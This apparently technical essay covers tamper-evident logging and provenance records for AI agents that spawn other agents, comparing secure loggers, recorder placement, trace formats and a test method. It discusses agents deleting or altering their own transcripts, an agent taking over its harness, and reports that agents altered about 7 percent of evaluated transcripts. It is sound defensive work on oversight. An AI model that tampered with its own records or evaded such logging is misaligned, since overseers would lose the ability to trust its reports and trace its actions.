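Replacing the keys doesn't help if the attacker gets to a record before the recorder signs it. Paccagnella and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker could do this. Most secure logging systems signed a record only after it had waited in a queue and reached an ordinary program. If the attacker became administrator during the wait, the record of the break-in was still unsigned, so the attacker could remove it. Hoang, Wu and Yuan report in *Faster Yet Safer* that this attack broke all the existing secure logging systems for Linux except KennyLoggings, which Paccagnella and colleagues had designed to resist it.

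In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar studied 15 recent flaws that let an ordinary Linux user become administrator. The three fastest attacks using these flaws shut down the logger 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds after launch. A recorder that takes longer than that to protect a record could lose the evidence of the break-in.

| System | Time from event to protection | What protects the record |
|---|---|---|
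| Linux audit, heavy load | 1 to 10 seconds | Storage, if the attacker can't reach it |
| eAudit, heavy load | Close to 100 milliseconds | The same |
| HardLog (2022) | None for the most critical events, up to 15 milliseconds for the rest | A separate device that accepts additions but not changes |
| KennyLoggings (2020) | Almost none | A tag |
| WinSeal | Usually 0.7 to 5 milliseconds, at most 10 | A remote server that accepts additions but not changes, with optional tags |

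KennyLoggings calculates the tag inside the kernel, during the system call that caused the event. To save time, it prepares about 3.2 megabytes of keys in advance. An attacker who later becomes administrator can still delete the record, but the auditor will know that something is missing. Custos, another system from 2020, keeps its signing key in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to be isolated even from the kernel. This protects the key, but a record can still be vulnerable before it reaches that environment.

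HardLog makes the program wait until the separate device has stored the most critical events, and stores other records there within 15 milliseconds. This preserves the records themselves, which a tag can't do. But it requires special hardware and a modified kernel, so most organisations couldn't add it to their existing machines.

Mishra and Sekar built WinSeal on eAudit, an earlier system that Sekar helped create. They found that eAudit's 16-millisecond limit on holding a record in a batch didn't work on a quiet machine. Each processor core checked only its own batch, and only when a program made a system call on that core. If the core sat idle, its last records could wait in memory for ten seconds on average, and in a few cases for nearly 100.

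In WinSeal's simplest new method, each time a core handles a system call, it also checks one other core's batch, rotating through the others, so busy cores clear the batches of idle ones. WinSeal then sends the records over an encrypted connection to a server that the attacker presumably can't reach. If the network fails, records build up on the machine, but the optional tags at least make it possible to detect whether any have been removed.

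### What does the protection cost?

Early reports put the slowdown from KennyLoggings and its successor QuickLog2 at around 10 percent. When Mishra and Sekar tested both systems under much heavier loads, the benchmarks took 6 to 10 times as long at the lowest load and about 30 times as long at the highest. Both systems have to finish the cryptography for one record before starting the next, so adding cores mostly increases waiting. QuickLog2's original test of the Redis database produced only about 4,000 events a second, while Mishra and Sekar aimed for loads closer to 300,000.

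WinSeal numbers each record and derives the record's key from that number, so several cores can calculate tags at once instead of queuing. In its tests, recording and fast delivery together slowed programs by 9.5 percent, and adding tags raised the slowdown to 15 percent. Nitro gives each core its own key and running tag for a similar reason.

Mishra and Sekar compared their own system with older systems, which had to run on old kernels inside virtual machines. But Zhao and colleagues independently found a related problem. In their seven stress tests, QuickLog2 lost between 31 and 98 percent of its log data, while Nitro never lost more than about 2 percent. A valid tag is weak evidence of what happened on a machine if the log has lost 98 percent of its records.

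In the older designs, losing one record prevents the auditor from verifying any that follow. WinSeal's numbering lets the auditor continue after a gap, but the auditor can't tell from the gap alone whether the recorder was overloaded or an attacker deleted records. A signed count of records the recorder itself dropped would help distinguish the two.

Most of this overhead comes from recording hundreds of thousands of system calls a second. Agents start far less often, so a harness can reasonably wait for a separate machine to confirm each start record.

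### When the agent can reach its own record

Harnesses commonly save transcripts as files under the developer's account, so a coding agent can edit or delete the record of its own work unless a sandbox prevents it.

An agent can destroy part of a lineage record without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose agent D briefs agent E to free up disk space. E finds several gigabytes of old transcripts, decides nobody needs them and deletes them, including the one that shows where the brief came from. Only a copy on another machine would help an investigator, because the hash chain would have been deleted along with the entries.

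If D has administrator rights inside a small virtual machine, D can alter that machine's kernel, the recorder inside it and any keys still in its memory. D can't alter the host's kernel without escaping from the virtual machine. Containers share the host's kernel. Administrator rights inside a container are usually more limited, but some containers have extra privileges that let a program load modules into the host's kernel.

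After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small-scale alterations to roughly 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts.

Signing the transcript gives limited protection because the harness holds the key. If an agent takes control of the harness halfway through a session, keys that had already been replaced still protect the first half of the transcript. If someone modified the harness before the session began, the signatures prove only that the modified harness wrote the transcript.

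Linux Provenance Modules partly addresses this. Before its recorder accepts a record from an application, it checks the program file's fingerprint against a list of approved versions. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that this check can't detect a program that an attacker takes over after it has started. The check would also work poorly for a harness that runs as a script, such as Gemini CLI, because the recorder would check the running program, Node.js, so an altered script could pass.

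### What agent tracing systems offer today

*From Agent Traces to Trust* sorts traces into three levels of assurance: ordinary logs, tamper-evident traces, and attested traces, which come with evidence that an outsider can check. The survey covers 71 works, and none of its descriptions of agent tracing systems establishes that a system's traces are tamper-evident or attested. As described, these systems write to a log that the agent's operator could edit, shorten or reorder.

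This finding depends on what the survey's sources describe, so some of the systems may have protections that those sources don't mention. The gap is still striking, given how long operating-system researchers have worked on the problem. One likely reason is that developers built most of these tools for debugging, and a developer fixing an agent has no motive to falsify its trace. Tampering becomes a concern when a customer, a regulator or the victim of an attack has to rely on a trace that the operator controls.

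Protection can also conflict with privacy, because a company may need to remove personal data from a transcript and a simple hash chain would treat the removal as tampering. The survey suggests committing only to the structure of a trace, meaning its nodes, edges and order, so that an auditor could detect missing or rearranged entries without reading what each agent was told. This seems a good compromise for spawn records, which contain mostly structure. The recorder could hash the text of each brief separately and keep the hash in the record if someone later had to delete the text. A short brief might be easy to guess and confirm from its hash, so the recorder should add a random value before hashing it and delete that value with the text.

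### Where should the recorder be?

Inam and colleagues rate recording through the kernel's security hooks, or from outside a virtual machine, as tamperproof but giving little insight into what a program was doing. They rate recording inside the application as giving much more insight but not tamperproof. Agents add two more possible places to record, because much of their activity passes through other organisations' computers.

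| Recorder | What it can record | Who could alter the record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the harness | Which agent made each request, and its full context | Anyone who can change the harness or its files, possibly including the agent | What a command does after it starts |
| On the host, outside the sandbox | Processes, files and connections, as far as the sandbox allows | The host's administrator | Which agent in a shared process was responsible |
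| At the model provider | Each request to the model and each response | The provider | What happened on the user's machine |
| At a tool service | Each request that reached the service, with its time and credential | The service's operator | Everything sent elsewhere |

The model provider is unusually well placed to check a transcript, because every request contains the context that the model received. An agent on a developer's laptop can't change the provider's copy. But the provider may delete requests after a short time, or agree not to keep them. It also can't tell B's requests from C's with certainty unless the harness labels them, and a compromised harness could swap the labels.

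A tool service records only the requests it receives, which can be enough to show that a transcript was altered. If C uploads a file and then removes the upload from its transcript, the service still has a record of the request. But that record may not identify C if several agents share a credential.

Several partial records are more useful together than any one alone. Suppose C removes a command from its transcript after running it. The host's log still records the start of shell 620, and the provider may still have the response in which the model proposed the command. C would have to alter both to hide the change. Comparing the records is much easier if they all contain C's instance identifier.

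The recorders should also be run by different organizations. During the July incident, OpenAI both provided the model and operated the agents, so its provider and harness logs were not independent in the way that Hugging Face's logs were. Separate recorders inside one company can protect against a misbehaving agent, but an outside auditor still has to trust the company.

A harness could use the model provider as an outside witness with little extra work. It already contacts the provider at every step, so it could include the number and tag of its latest log entry in each request. The provider would need to save only those two values and could delete the rest of the request. If C's transcript later ended at entry 300 and the provider had received number 304, at least four entries would be missing. An agent that took over the harness could send false values from then on, but it couldn't take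 back the ones already sent. If the operator is also the provider, the values should go to another organisation.

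## What should a record of agent spawning contain?

Someone investigating agent E needs to know where it came from, what text it started with, who wanted it and when it stopped. Several formats can hold some of these facts and one can hold all of them, but a log can follow any of these formats and still leave facts out.

### What existing formats can express

The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a general provenance model with three core types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a brief. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a run of a program. An agent is a person, an organisation or running software that bears some responsibility for what happened. *PROV-DM* lets one thing be both an activity and an agent, which suits an AI agent instance.

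PROV's start relation has more detail than a parent field. It can include a trigger, which is the entity that set off the new activity, and a starter, which is the activity that produced the trigger. In the running example, D wrote a scheduled job and the developer later changed its start time, so E's start might look like this, with shortened times:

```
wasGeneratedBy(job_v1, D, 16:20)
wasDerivedFrom(job_v2, job_v1, [type = Revision])
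wasGeneratedBy(job_v2, developer_edit, 17:10)
wasStartedBy(E, job_v2, developer_edit, 03:00)
actedOnBehalfOf(E, D)
```

The fourth line gives the developer's edit as the starter because that edit produced the version of the job that ran. The last line is needed to record D as the requester. A tool that wrote only the start relation would produce valid PROV, but the record would lead an investigator to the developer first.

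PROV can also describe a context fork, as a derivation of C's starting context from A's. Copying some or all of an entity is a subtype of derivation that PROV calls quotation. PROV also has an end relation corresponding to the start relation. It can group statements into a named bundle and record who made them, so the harness's account and the kernel's can stay separate.

The weakness is that most of this is optional. A start relation that contains only the new activity and a time is valid.

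*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to scientific workflows that include AI agents. It adds types for agents, tool runs, prompts and model calls. The paper applies this extension to a planned 3D-printing system in which an agent chooses the settings for each layer of a metal part, and each choice informs the next. If a layer goes wrong, a user can trace the decision back to the prompt, simulation results and sensor data.

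The paper describes no relation for recording that one agent started another, that a context was copied, or that an agent ended. A developer could use PROV's own relations for all three, but the implementation saves only an agent's identifier and name.

*Agent libOS* comes closer to an operating system's process table. Each agent's state includes its children, and spawn, fork and exit are explicit operations rather than remarks in the chat history. The runtime also records who granted each permission and how it passed from one agent to another. These permission records can help identify who requested an agent, although whoever granted a permission may not be the one who made the request.

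For each model call, the runtime saves a list of the stored objects it considered including in the context. The list shows whether the runtime included each object, why, and whether it shortened the object's text. If the runtime left out a note because the context was full, an investigator can rule out that note as a direct influence on the call.

The runtime treats evidence as complete only when every required record and link is present. In 33 scripted tasks, every action the agents performed had a matching audit record. Three simpler wrappers had no such records, but they lacked the recording machinery by design, so the comparison isn't very informative. A diagnostic is more useful: the researchers deliberately withheld required evidence, counted the result as invalid, and excluded it from the safety figures.

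### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for tracing what software does. Its basic unit is a span, which records one operation with a start time, an end time and usually the identifier of a parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists span types for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool.

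These conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.41 separated calls to remote agents from calls to local ones. The project has since moved the conventions to their own repository, which had no published release in June 2026. TrueFoundry still described them as in development in August.

`create_agent` is a poor match for spawning because it typically sets up an agent on a remote service, under a name such as "support-router", and the service may then run that agent many times. Invoking an agent is closer to starting an instance. If A invokes B and waits for the answer, B's span is nested inside A's, so A is clearly the parent.

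Three other cases are harder:

- No type of span marks a context fork, so B's start and C's would look alike.
- E starts hours after D ends. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to one in another trace, but only if the job carries D's identifier.
- Tracing libraries normally send a span when it ends, so a crash of process 4100 could erase the evidence that B and C had ever started.

In 2025, a contributor proposed that OpenTelemetry add an attribute for an agent's parent. A reviewer replied that OpenTelemetry doesn't recommend defining attributes that no convention refers to. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues more broadly that the agent's identifier, name and version show which software ran but not who authorised it to act. This criticism seems fair, since developers designed the conventions mainly for debugging.

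### What product logs add

Codex saves a link from each parent thread to its child, but the link doesn't show whether the child began with a copied context, who asked for the child or when it ended. Claude Code's hooks can log when a subagent starts and stops, but a resumed subagent keeps its old identifier.

The AI software for Drupal, a system for managing websites, shows the problem with each product inventing its own fields. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* explains that a parent and its subagent share one thread tag, while a separate, ad hoc attribute identifies the parent request. Every program that displays the logs has to work out this grouping for itself, and one update introduced a new prefix that no existing program could read.

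| Format | Parent instance | Context fork | Separate requester | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Yes | Yes, as a derivation | Yes | Yes |
| PROV-AGENT | Only with PROV's own relations | Only with PROV's own relations | Only with PROV's own relations | Only with PROV's own relations |
| Agent libOS | Yes | Yes | Partly, through permissions | Yes |
| OpenTelemetry | Yes, for nested calls | No type of span for it | No | End of a call, if the span survives |
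| Codex's saved link | Yes | Not from the link | Not from the link | Not from the link |
| Drupal's thread tag and parent attribute | Parent request only | Not from these fields | Not from these fields | Not from these fields |

### A minimal record, field by field

A harness needs to write one record when an instance starts and another when it ends. Each field below prevents a particular mistake.

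| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| New instance identifier | Monday's run and Tuesday's resumed run look like one agent |
| Creator and requester | E's ancestry stops at the scheduler |
| Edge type, with the last message copied | Nobody can tell whether C inherited a planted instruction from A |
| Hash of the starting context or brief | Nobody can confirm that a saved brief is the one the agent received |
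| Model and harness versions | A fault in one release looks like a fault in the brief |
| Host, sandbox and process identifiers | Nobody can match the agent to the kernel's log |
| Time and sequence number | A lost record leaves no gap, and the order of events is uncertain |
| Who observed each fact | C's mistaken claim to be A looks like an observation |
| End record with a reason | A crashed agent looks like one that finished or is still running |

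*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives further reasons for the version field. Investigators can use it to group incidents involving the same system, and they need it to reconstruct a run. For that they would also want the random seed and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. The log metadata the paper recommends includes times and identifiers for the user, session, model and component, but not for a parent instance. Investigating A to E would be very difficult without one.

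The edge field can contain several edges, as it does for C. A crashed agent can't write its own end record, so the harness or a supervisor has to add one later, listing "presumed crashed" as the reason and itself as the observer.

### The records for A to E

The identifiers, times and hashes here are invented, and real hashes are much longer. All five agents run on one host. A real record would also include each process's start time and the machine's boot identifier.

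| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | `a04` | `b12` | `c17` | `d71` | `e26` |
| Creator | Developer's shell | `a04` | `a04` | Container service | Scheduler |
| Requester | Developer | `a04` | `a04` | `b12` | `d71` |
| Context copied from | None | None | `a04`, messages 1–30 | None | None |
| Briefed by | Developer | `a04` | `a04` | `b12` | `d71`, in job version 2 |
| Hash of first request | `91c3` | `5e0a` | `d827` | `40bf` | `7a16` |
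| Model, harness | M1, 2.8 | M1, 2.8 | M1, 2.8 | M1, 2.8 | M1, 2.9 |
| Location | Process 4100 | Process 4100 | Process 4100 | Sandbox `f3a9`, process 7312 | Process 8120 |
| Start | 15:40 | 15:52 | 16:01 | 16:10 | 03:00, next day |
| Recorder, record number | Harness 4100, 1 | Harness 4100, 2 | Harness 4100, 3 | Harness 4100, 4 | Harness 8120, 1 |
| Who observed the requester | Login service | Harness 4100 | Harness 4100 | Harness 4100 | Scheduler, when `d71` saved the job |

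The end records are shorter.

| Instance | End | Reason | Result returned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `d71` | 16:40 | Finished | `b12`, message 15 |
| `b12` | 16:44 | Finished | `a04`, message 34 |
| `c17` | 16:47 | Finished | `a04`, message 38 |
| `a04` | 16:55 | Developer closed the session | Developer |
| `e26` | 03:06, next day | Finished | The job's output log |

The investigator also has the job's history and the file events:

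- At 16:20, `d71` saves version 1 of the job, whose brief for E is "free up disk space".
- At 16:25, a shell with `c17` in its environment writes a file containing "old backups are no longer needed".
- At 17:10, the developer changes the job's start time, which creates version 2.
- At 03:02, `e26` reads the file.

### Who was responsible for E?

The developer started A, A requested B, B requested D, and the scheduler created E at D's request. The developer also chose the hour at which E ran.

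This is a chain of requests, and it doesn't divide the blame. PROV treats delegation the same way. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them have some responsibility, but PROV doesn't specify how much each has.

### What could have influenced E?

The spawn records lead back from D's brief for E to B's brief for D and A's brief for B. They also contain the hash of E's first request, which covers any standing instructions that the harness added. E ran on a newer version of the harness than the others, so the software change is another possible influence.

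The spawn records alone wouldn't link C to E, because E doesn't descend from C. The file events show the connection, since E read a file that C's shell had written. C had begun with A's first 30 messages, so a planted instruction in any of them could have reached E through the file.

The times also rule out some influences on E. D saved the brief at 16:20, so nothing D read in its last 20 minutes could have shaped the brief. B's report reached A at 16:44, after C's shell had written the file, so it couldn't have reached E through C. The developer might have seen that report in A's session before editing the job, but the edit changed only when E ran, not its brief.

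### Did the developer agree to the deletion?

Suppose E deleted the backups. The job's history shows that the developer edited the job nearly ten hours earlier, but not whether the developer read the brief or only changed the hour. Even a developer who read "free up disk space" might not have expected E to delete backups. Adding fields to the record wouldn't settle what the developer read or expected, so the investigator would have to ask the developer.

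### What would the records cost?

Spawn records take up little space. If an organisation starts 1,000 agents a day and recording each agent's start and end takes 2 kilobytes, a year of records takes about 730 megabytes. Starting contexts are larger. At an average of 50,000 tokens and roughly four bytes a token, each context takes 200 kilobytes, and a year of them takes 73 gigabytes.

For a context fork, the harness can save a reference to the parent's messages instead of a second copy. C's record would then need only "`a04`, messages 1–30" and the task that A added. However, deleting A's transcript would also delete most of C's starting context.

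Privacy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than disk space, because a starting context can contain passwords, customer details or private messages. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting the logs in incident reports while keeping complete ones for investigators who need them. They recommend a default retention period that a company can extend if an investigation begins, and longer periods for agents in riskier settings, such as helping with financial decisions. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, it normally kept nothing.

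*Agent libOS* can reduce old model-call records from the full text to a summary and then to a hash, while keeping the links between records. Someone who has saved a copy of the text can check it against the hash, but no one can recover the text from the hash alone.

A fixed retention period doesn't suit scheduled work, because a nightly job like D's can keep running after the record of its brief has been deleted. It is better to keep each brief for as long as it can still start an agent, and then for the normal retention period.

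Harness makers already have most of the fields, since a harness must know which model to call and where to return the result. The requester is the hardest field to fill because its value has to pass through schedulers, queues and container services that other people maintain. The OpenTelemetry conventions for naming fields are also unfinished. Tracing libraries built for version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep the older names by default, so two libraries on one machine may use different names for the same field. For now, a harness maker could save the minimal record in its own format and also emit OpenTelemetry spans that carry the instance identifier.

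### Testing whether the records work

A harness maker could check the records by running a tree of agents whose shape is known in advance. A script would supply the model's responses, so that A always starts B, branches C and so on, and would keep the true edges in a separate file. The tool under test would get only the logs and would have to reconstruct the edges, including their types. Two scores measure the result:

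precision = correct edges reported / all edges reported

recall = correct edges reported / all true edges

Suppose the test covers five edges from the running example: A started B, A started C, C's context came from A, B requested D, and D requested E. A tool that matches events by time reports three edges: A started B, A started C, and C requested D. Two of these three are correct, so its precision is 67 percent. It found two of the five true edges, so its recall is 40 percent.

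The script should include the cases in which lineage usually breaks:

- an agent that finishes within a second
- a conversation that resumes in another process
- two agents that run the same command at the same moment
- a virtual machine that a service restores twice from one snapshot
- an agent that gives the wrong parent
- a harness that crashes before it writes the end record

Each way of starting an agent needs its own recall score. If 95 of 100 starts happen inside one process and five go through a scheduler, a tool that records the 95 but misses all five scheduled starts still has 95 percent recall overall.

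Some tools will report that either B or C requested D, which reflects the uncertainty better than a guess. The test should score such answers separately, by how often they include the true parent and how many candidates they list. It should also delete some records at random, similar to the withheld evidence in Agent libOS, and check that the tool reports a gap instead of inventing an edge.

No published benchmark appears to test whether someone can recover an agent's correct parent from the logs, though the evidence is indirect. *From Agent Traces to Trust* catalogues 26 benchmarks and datasets and concludes that none evaluates the complete provenance chain. The survey followed citations from fifteen starting works, so it could have missed a benchmark, and a benchmark could also test spawn edges without covering the whole chain. Souza and colleagues demonstrated their model with five example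 queries but didn't measure accuracy. The audit score in Agent libOS measures only whether each action has a record.

The test uses a script in place of the model, so it would need no paid model calls, and a harness maker could afford to repeat it before every release.
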